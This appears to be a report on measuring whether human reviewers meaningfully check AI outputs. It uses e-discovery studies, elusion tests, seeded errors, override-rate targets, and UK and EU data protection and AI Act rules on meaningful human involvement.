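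In five of these reviews, solicitors who knew the case well also checked the shared documents. They disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. In one category, for example, two barristers agreed on 74% of documents, and the solicitors agreed with one of them on 72% and with the other on 69%. Many disagreements were also large. On a four-point relevance scale, one pair of barristers differed by at least two points on a fifth of the documents.

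The shared documents did help the team spot people whose idea of relevance had drifted. Late in one review, a barrister was still marking 97% of a batch relevant, while two colleagues at a similar stage had fallen to 15% and 3%. If an AI had pre-labelled the documents, this barrister would have overridden many "not relevant" labels. Judged by override rate alone, the barrister might have seemed the most alert person on the team.

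Lawyers can disagree about the right label, so a firm can let whoever settles disagreements mark a label as debatable. If 40 of 1,000 labels are clearly wrong and another 30 are debatable, the manager can report an error rate of 4% to 7%. The errors planted to test reviewers should come only from the 40 clear ones, since it makes little sense to mark a lawyer down for accepting a label that other lawyers would defend.

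### The Redgrave study

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a working paper that compared an AI workflow with a conventional human review. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that both covered the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A responsive document had to contain evidence that someone had followed, broken or recklessly ignored US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

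One lawyer ran the AI workflow with Relativity's aiR for Review. In the other workflow, 24 people used active learning, in which software sends reviewers the documents most likely to be responsive and learns from how they code them. *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), by Cimplifi, which supplied the team, says the reviewers did not know they were in a study. An expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either workflow's results and found 73 responsive.

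| | AI workflow | 24-person team |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of responsive documents found) | 88% | 64% |
| Precision (share of documents marked responsive that were) | 29% | 39% |
| Responsive documents among those set aside | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of work | 18 | 1,123 |

These recall figures mean that the AI found about 64 of the 73 responsive documents and the team found about 47. With so few documents, the true recall could plausibly be between 78% and 93% for the AI and between 53% and 74% for the team. The AI's recall is still higher, although a different team might have done better. The AI also wrongly marked more documents as responsive than the team did, which would leave more work for whoever checked its results.

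### How a standard check arrived at 100%

The active-learning software had reported that the team's review found 100% of the responsive documents. This figure came from an elusion test, a common e-discovery check that samples the documents the software rated unlikely to be responsive and never showed to anyone. The sample contained no responsive documents, so the software calculated that the review had missed none.

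ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article on the website of an e-discovery professional association, quotes the working paper's explanation of where the missed documents were. Reviewers had opened responsive documents and wrongly coded them as not responsive. Those documents were not in the pile that the test sampled. The software also treated the wrong codes as correct and learned from them.

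The article gives a hypothetical example of how large the gap can be in a collection of five million documents.

| Group | Documents | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer coded responsive | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Reviewer coded not responsive | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Nobody opened | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test samples only the last group and assumes that every human decision was right, which gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and his example assumes that reviewers wrongly rejected a great many documents. But ACEDS reports that judges in the Uber and insulin-pricing lawsuits refused to accept an elusion test alone.

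People who check an elusion sample also have a reason to find nothing, because each responsive document they find lowers the reported recall. Harbison and colleagues found that recall in one category was 43% when they also sampled documents that reviewers had coded. Elusion tests by two different pairs of reviewers gave estimates of 67% and 93%.

A firm that monitors overrides can easily make the same mistake. If it double-checks only the "not relevant" labels on documents that nobody opened, it learns about the model but not about its reviewers. The blind sample needs to mix labels that reviewers accepted, overrode and never saw, so that the second reviewer can't tell which is which.

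### Was the expert corrected or persuaded?

In the second stage of the Redgrave study, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had coded as not responsive and the AI had labelled responsive. This time he could see the AI's reasoning and the passages it cited. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline.

Keeling, who led the study, takes this as evidence that the AI helped the expert find documents he had missed. He points out that the expert usually kept his original decision and so was not simply deferring to the AI.

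Cameron objects that the AI's reasoning may have been persuasive without being right. No second expert ruled on the ten changed documents. The test was also one-sided, since nobody showed the expert the AI's case against documents he had coded as responsive. Cameron goes too far in calling the result automation bias caught in real conditions, because the expert rejected the AI's view on 135 of the 151 documents and nobody has shown that any of the changes were wrong.

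If the ten changes were right, the expert first missed ten of the 83 responsive documents (12%). Anyone who used his first answers to grade other reviewers would then have marked some of them down unfairly. The AI's recall is 88% or 89% whichever set of answers is right, but its precision is 29% under his first answers and about 34% under his revised ones.

The expert might also have changed some answers just because he read the documents twice. When Grossman reconsidered ten of her most doubtful rulings, without any AI-generated arguments against them, she confirmed only five.

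Cameron proposes that the first expert read the AI's reasoning and reconsider the documents that only the AI or only he had called responsive. An independent expert would judge the results. If the AI's reasoning helps the first expert correct his mistakes, his changes should mostly match the independent expert's answers. If it merely persuades him, he will move towards the AI's answer about as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. He would also reread a comparison group of documents without the AI's reasoning, to show how many answers change anyway.

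Redgrave's sample was too small for this. The AI missed only about nine of the 73 documents that the expert had called responsive, which left few cases for testing the other direction. Until someone runs a larger study, a firm should have its second reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's reasoning, and it should keep both answers if they later change their minds.

### Review time, opened sources and stated reasons

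Seeding and second reviews take up lawyers' time, so managers also use data that the software already records, most commonly review time. A lawyer who accepts a 40-page contract in four seconds hasn't read it in that time, but may have read an identical copy a minute earlier. A long review time is even weaker evidence that the lawyer did read the contract, because they may have been on the phone.

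Review time also doesn't reliably increase when something is wrong, as the emissions annotators showed. Zheng and colleagues found the same in their main experiment, where 180 people each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. Two of the assistant's three answers broke a stated requirement, but participants spent no longer on those than on the sound one.

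Differences in review time between groups can be more useful. In one study, the assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before giving its answers. These participants felt better understood, but they spent less time checking and accepted more of the faulty answers. If lawyers start working faster after a change to the review screen, the manager has good reason to test them with planted errors.

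Many tools also record whether a reviewer opened the source page. This record is most informative when the reviewer can find the error only by checking the source. In the *Counting the Bandages* experiment, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs against company accounts. It caught none of the planted errors when it could look up no figures, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all with nine. People may behave differently, but a lawyer who can't see the contract has no better way to tell that a plausible date is wrong. But if the screen already shows the relevant passage, a lawyer can check the date without opening anything.

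Opening a source doesn't show that the reviewer noticed a problem. In the *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) experiment, people whose search answers came with references spent more time and clicked more, but showed no sign of noticing when the references were invalid. Zheng and colleagues' participants opened sources for between 37% and 46% of answers. Opening them couldn't have revealed the planted errors, because the faulty answers were accurate to their sources. Participants had to compare the answers with their own instructions to find the errors. A lawyer may open an email and confirm every fact in the AI's rationale without noticing that the AI has misapplied the definition of privilege.

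Written reasons can be better evidence. If a lawyer changes a date and cites a clause that the AI's rationale never mentioned, the lawyer has almost certainly read that clause. But a reviewer in a hurry can paste in the AI's rationale, pick the first option on a list, or have another AI write a plausible reason.

Reviewers' reasons are most useful for seeded errors, because the manager knows what the reviewer should have found. Zheng and colleagues recorded whether participants accepted each answer unchanged and, when they asked for changes, whether they named the broken requirement. A firm needs to make the same distinction. If a lawyer improves the wording of a seeded summary but leaves the wrong notice period in place, the log will show an override, but the manager should count the error as missed.

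## How regulators and managers use override rates

Regulators ask organisations to record overrides because the records can help show whether a person really took part in a decision. None of the UK and EU texts discussed here sets a minimum or maximum override rate, so a manager who adopts a target does so without a legal standard to support it.

### What the UK regulator asks for

*Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates what the regulator expects from what it only suggests. The ICO expects organisations to log every override with the reason for it, train their reviewers, give them a manageable caseload, and make them independent enough to influence senior staff. It also expects a way to re-review or reverse decisions, for example after finding one "rogue" reviewer. A new body took over the ICO's functions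 as data protection regulator on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

The ICO toolkit's suggestions include "mystery shopping", which involves deliberately misleading information. The wording is unclear, but the ICO probably means testing whether reviewers object when the AI's output is wrong, much like seeding errors. Organisations also have to set their own target for the AI's accuracy and decide how far results may fall short of it, but the toolkit has no similar requirement for override rates.

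In 2019, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the ICO wanted regular risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. The law might treat their decisions as "solely automated", even though a person formally made them. The ICO also wanted reviewers to feel confident that they wouldn't be penalised for overriding the AI.

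Routine agreement alone is not enough to fail that test, so a reviewer who never overrides the AI could still pass by showing how they checked its output. A log that records reasons only for overrides would hold no evidence of those checks. The toolkit partly fills this gap, because the ICO also expects organisations to log review decisions in general, with the considerations behind them.

### Why "solely automated" matters

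The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK GDPR's special rules apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and no human is meaningfully involved. Refusing someone a benefit, a job or credit can meet this test.

Most document review in lawsuits doesn't decide anything as serious as whether someone keeps their home. A relevance label on an email about late deliveries, for example, determines whether the other side sees the email. The consequences are more serious when a council uses AI to read benefit claimants' bank statements or an insurer's model recommends rejecting claims.

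In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts strict conditions on significant decisions that are solely automated. An organisation whose reviewers approve everything unread may therefore break the law without meaning to automate the decision. The UK had the same rule until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it (Mondaq, *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*). Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, dates the change to 5 February 2026. UK organisations can now automate significant decisions more freely, but they must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

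To count as meaningfully involved under the ICO's draft, a person should understand the system, consider the relevant information, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. The standard applies to every decision, so the ICO says ad hoc spot checks are not enough. An override rate can't show that an organisation meets this standard, because it is an average over many decisions.

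The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on how employers use recruitment tools, describes a tool that scores job applicants as green, amber or red. The hiring manager reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. Most of the employers it dealt with had believed that their tools only supported human decisions.

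Suppose this manager has 100 applicants, reads the 50 with green and amber scores, and overrides the tool on ten of them. The overall override rate is 10%, which looks respectable, but the rate is 20% for the applicants the manager read and zero for the 50 rejected as red. Anyone who reviews significant decisions should therefore calculate the rate separately for each outcome the AI recommends, especially the outcome that harms people.

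The ICO's draft guidance was still not final in late 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported in August that the ICO had promised a final version that summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, describes the guidance as forthcoming. Courts will have to take a related code of practice into account, but Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect until 2027.

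The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions, takes a stricter view than the ICO, though it doesn't offer this as a legal interpretation. It wants organisations to presume that decisions are automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to design oversight accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decision about each suspect but often followed the tool. Under this approach, an organisation wouldn't have to prove automation bias before acting on it.

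### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision. Under Article 14, a system's provider, usually its developer, must enable the people overseeing the system to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sorting a company's emails for a contract dispute will usually not count as high-risk, although some uses in legal proceedings do.

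Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act places the explicit duty on the provider, which has less control over the problem than the organisation using the system. The provider can change the screen and the instructions, but the organisation sets the workload, deadlines and training. They argue that the organisation should also have to make its reviewers aware of automation bias. They also worry that providers will try to satisfy Article 14 with a written warning, which they consider too little because the article requires oversight to be effective.

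Enforcing the duty is hard because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator might point to biased decisions as evidence that the awareness measures failed, but a single accepted error rarely proves bias. Rerunning the review as an experiment after a dispute begins would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and check the timestamps for signs of inattention.

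The two sides may also disagree about what counts as an error. In one of their examples, a hiring tool's provider considers a shortlist fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 75%. The reviewer sees that this breaches the provider's standard but may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics. If the reviewer accepts the shortlist, nobody can say whether this was automation bias until it is settled which standard applies.

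The cost problem is much smaller for a firm that already tests its reviewers with seeded errors. If they had caught only 20% of clear seeded errors in the months before the dispute, that would be far better evidence than time stamps, although it would still describe the reviewers' habits rather than the disputed decision. Firms may choose not to test at all because a bad result could be used against them, so regulators would do well to count regular testing in a firm's favour.

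Laux and Ruschemeier also warn about overcorrection. A provider worried about Article 14 could design its system to make reviewers object too often. The extra mistakes would harm the organisation using the system and the people whose correct decisions the reviewers changed.

### When the override rate becomes a target

A manager can cause overcorrection by telling reviewers to override more. Suppose a lawyer receives 500 relevance labels a week, and 50 are wrong. The lawyer reads only half of the labels and makes about 25 overrides, of which 20 correct real errors and 5 change correct labels. The manager sees the 5% override rate and requires at least 8%, or 40 overrides.

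Reading the other 250 documents would produce about 25 more overrides and catch another 20 errors, but it would take more than 12 hours at three minutes each. Changing 15 issue tags takes a few minutes, and if the tool counts every edit as an override, the lawyer reaches an 8% override rate while still missing 30 wrong labels.

The manager could close this loophole by counting only reversed labels, but gaming the target would then add errors. If the lawyer reverses 15 unread labels at random, 13 or 14 of them will have been correct, so the number of wrong labels after review rises from about 35 to about 47.

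Penalties push reviewers the other way, toward accepting labels. Suppose a senior lawyer checks every override and criticises the mistaken ones, but only 2% of wrongly accepted labels come to light. A reviewer who is 70% sure that a label is wrong has a 30% chance of criticism for overriding it and a 1.4% chance for accepting it. Accepting the label is much safer for the reviewer, even though the client would want the override.

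Let a be the chance that someone discovers a mistaken override and b the chance that someone discovers a wrongly accepted label. If criticism is equally unpleasant in both cases, a reviewer who wants to avoid it should override only when the probability that the label is wrong exceeds a/(a + b). With a at 100% and b at 2%, the reviewer needs to be 98% sure. If the firm instead checks a random 10% of overrides and 10% of acceptances, the reviewer needs to be only 50% sure. Seeded errors also lower this threshold because they raise b.

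Staff at the Polish job centres had to justify corrections but not acceptances. The ICO's 2019 statement that reviewers shouldn't fear a penalty for overriding is therefore sensible, but a promise from management not to penalise them won't achieve much if the firm still checks only overrides.

A firm that wants a target should use the detection rate on seeded errors together with override accuracy, the share of overrides that were right. A reviewer who changes labels indiscriminately will catch more seeded errors but have worse override accuracy, and one who accepts everything will catch none. Reviewers can still game both measures by learning to recognise the seeded errors, but that is harder than changing a few labels.

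### Choosing a response

Managers who respond to a low override rate can easily believe that the response worked when it did nothing. Suppose ten equally careful reviewers each check 200 outputs a month and have a true override rate of 5%, so that each is expected to make ten overrides. By chance, the lowest of the ten will typically make only five or six. If the manager retrains that person, the next month's count will probably be close to ten, and the training will seem to have nearly doubled the rate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The manager can check for a real effect by training a random half of the reviewers with low rates and comparing them with the other half.

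The right response depends on what the seeded errors, second reviews and conversations with reviewers have shown.

| What the checks show | Response to try first |
|---|---|
| One reviewer misses errors that colleagues catch | Private feedback on specific documents |
| Reviewers skip documents when the queue is long | A lighter caseload or a smaller queue |
| Reviewers notice errors but don't record them | Less effort per override, and equal checks on acceptances |
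| Reviewers read the documents but miss one kind of error | Training on examples of that error |
| Reviewers can't see what they need to judge the output | A redesigned screen |
| Careful review finds almost nothing to correct | Removal of the step, with regular sampling |
| The model has become much worse | A return to the old model or to manual review |

Private feedback is the easiest option, and it works best when the manager asks why the reviewer missed an error. A manager who goes through three missed errors with the reviewer may learn that the attachments wouldn't load, which retraining would not fix.

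A lighter caseload costs more, but a firm can sometimes get a similar benefit by choosing better which labels to review. Suppose lawyers receive 1,000 labels a week, 100 of them wrong, and have time to review only half properly. If they detect 80% of the errors they see, reviewing a random half catches 40. If the 500 labels with the lowest confidence scores contain 80 of the errors, reviewing those instead catches 64. The firm would still need to sample the other half to check for errors among high-confidence labels. It should also avoid this approach for significant decisions about people unless it is prepared to treat the unread half as automated.

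Training that shows reviewers the model's actual mistakes is more likely to help them tell wrong outputs from correct ones than training in general scepticism, which mostly makes them quicker to object. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO wanted reviewers to learn a healthy scepticism and get a sense of how often the system could be wrong.

A firm that redesigns its review screen should compare detection rates and false override rates before and after the change. The override rate can fall even when decisions improve overall, as it did in the car-price experiment.

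Removing a review step is reasonable if it adds little, but an override rate of zero isn't enough reason to remove one. Suppose a model extracts 10,000 dates and gets 20 wrong. Reviewers who detect 80% of errors catch 16 of them, and at a minute per date, the review takes 167 hours. If they also change 0.1% of the correct dates, they add about 10 new errors, so the review leaves only 6 fewer wrong dates. Most firms would do better to spend the time elsewhere, unless one missed deadline could be disastrous.

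Removing human review from significant decisions about people also changes which legal rules apply. The ICO lets UK employers either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or accept that the decision is automated and provide the required safeguards. An openly automated decision that people can contest may protect them better than a review in name only. EU employers have less choice because Article 22 of the GDPR may not allow them to automate the decision.

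Sometimes the problem is the AI system rather than the reviewers. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggests having a fallback, such as manual review, for when reviewers find a fault that casts doubt on the whole system. If the model's error rate suddenly triples, pausing the model is better than asking tired reviewers to catch three times as many errors.

### Reporting rates by name

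Managers have good reasons to want override rates for individual reviewers. If three people in a team of four each override 6% of similar outputs and the fourth overrides none, the team's rate is 4.5%, which may not worry anyone. Managers also need to know who made each decision so they can give useful feedback and, if a reviewer has misunderstood the instructions, find that reviewer's other decisions.

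The main argument against named reports is that they tie a person's reputation to a number that depends partly on luck and case mix. If a monthly report on 50 equally careful reviewers flags anyone below the lower 95% limit, each person has about a 2.5% chance of a flag in any month, and around 13 of them will get at least one within a year. With limits of three standard errors, the number drops to about one. Reviewers who know that colleagues will see their rates may also avoid difficult documents or copy the team average, which makes the data worse.

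It is better to keep names in the log but limit who sees them. Reviewers can see their own results, supervisors can see enough to help them, and senior managers can see team totals. Before a result affects someone's job, the firm should have a second opinion on the disputed documents and enough seeded errors to meet the airport researchers' standard of reliability.

Data protection law also covers the reviewers, because a named reviewer's override rate is personal data. The ICO's draft guidance gives the example of a factory worker whose pay depends on an algorithm's assessment of their productivity, with no meaningful human review. The ICO treats this as a solely automated decision with a significant effect. A law firm that automatically cut the bonuses of reviewers with low override rates could be making the same kind of decision. In another example, a manager reviews attendance data before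 warning an employee about lateness, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. A supervisor who wants to discipline a lawyer for approving labels without reading the documents would likewise need to look at the evidence first, rather than just approve the software's list of names.
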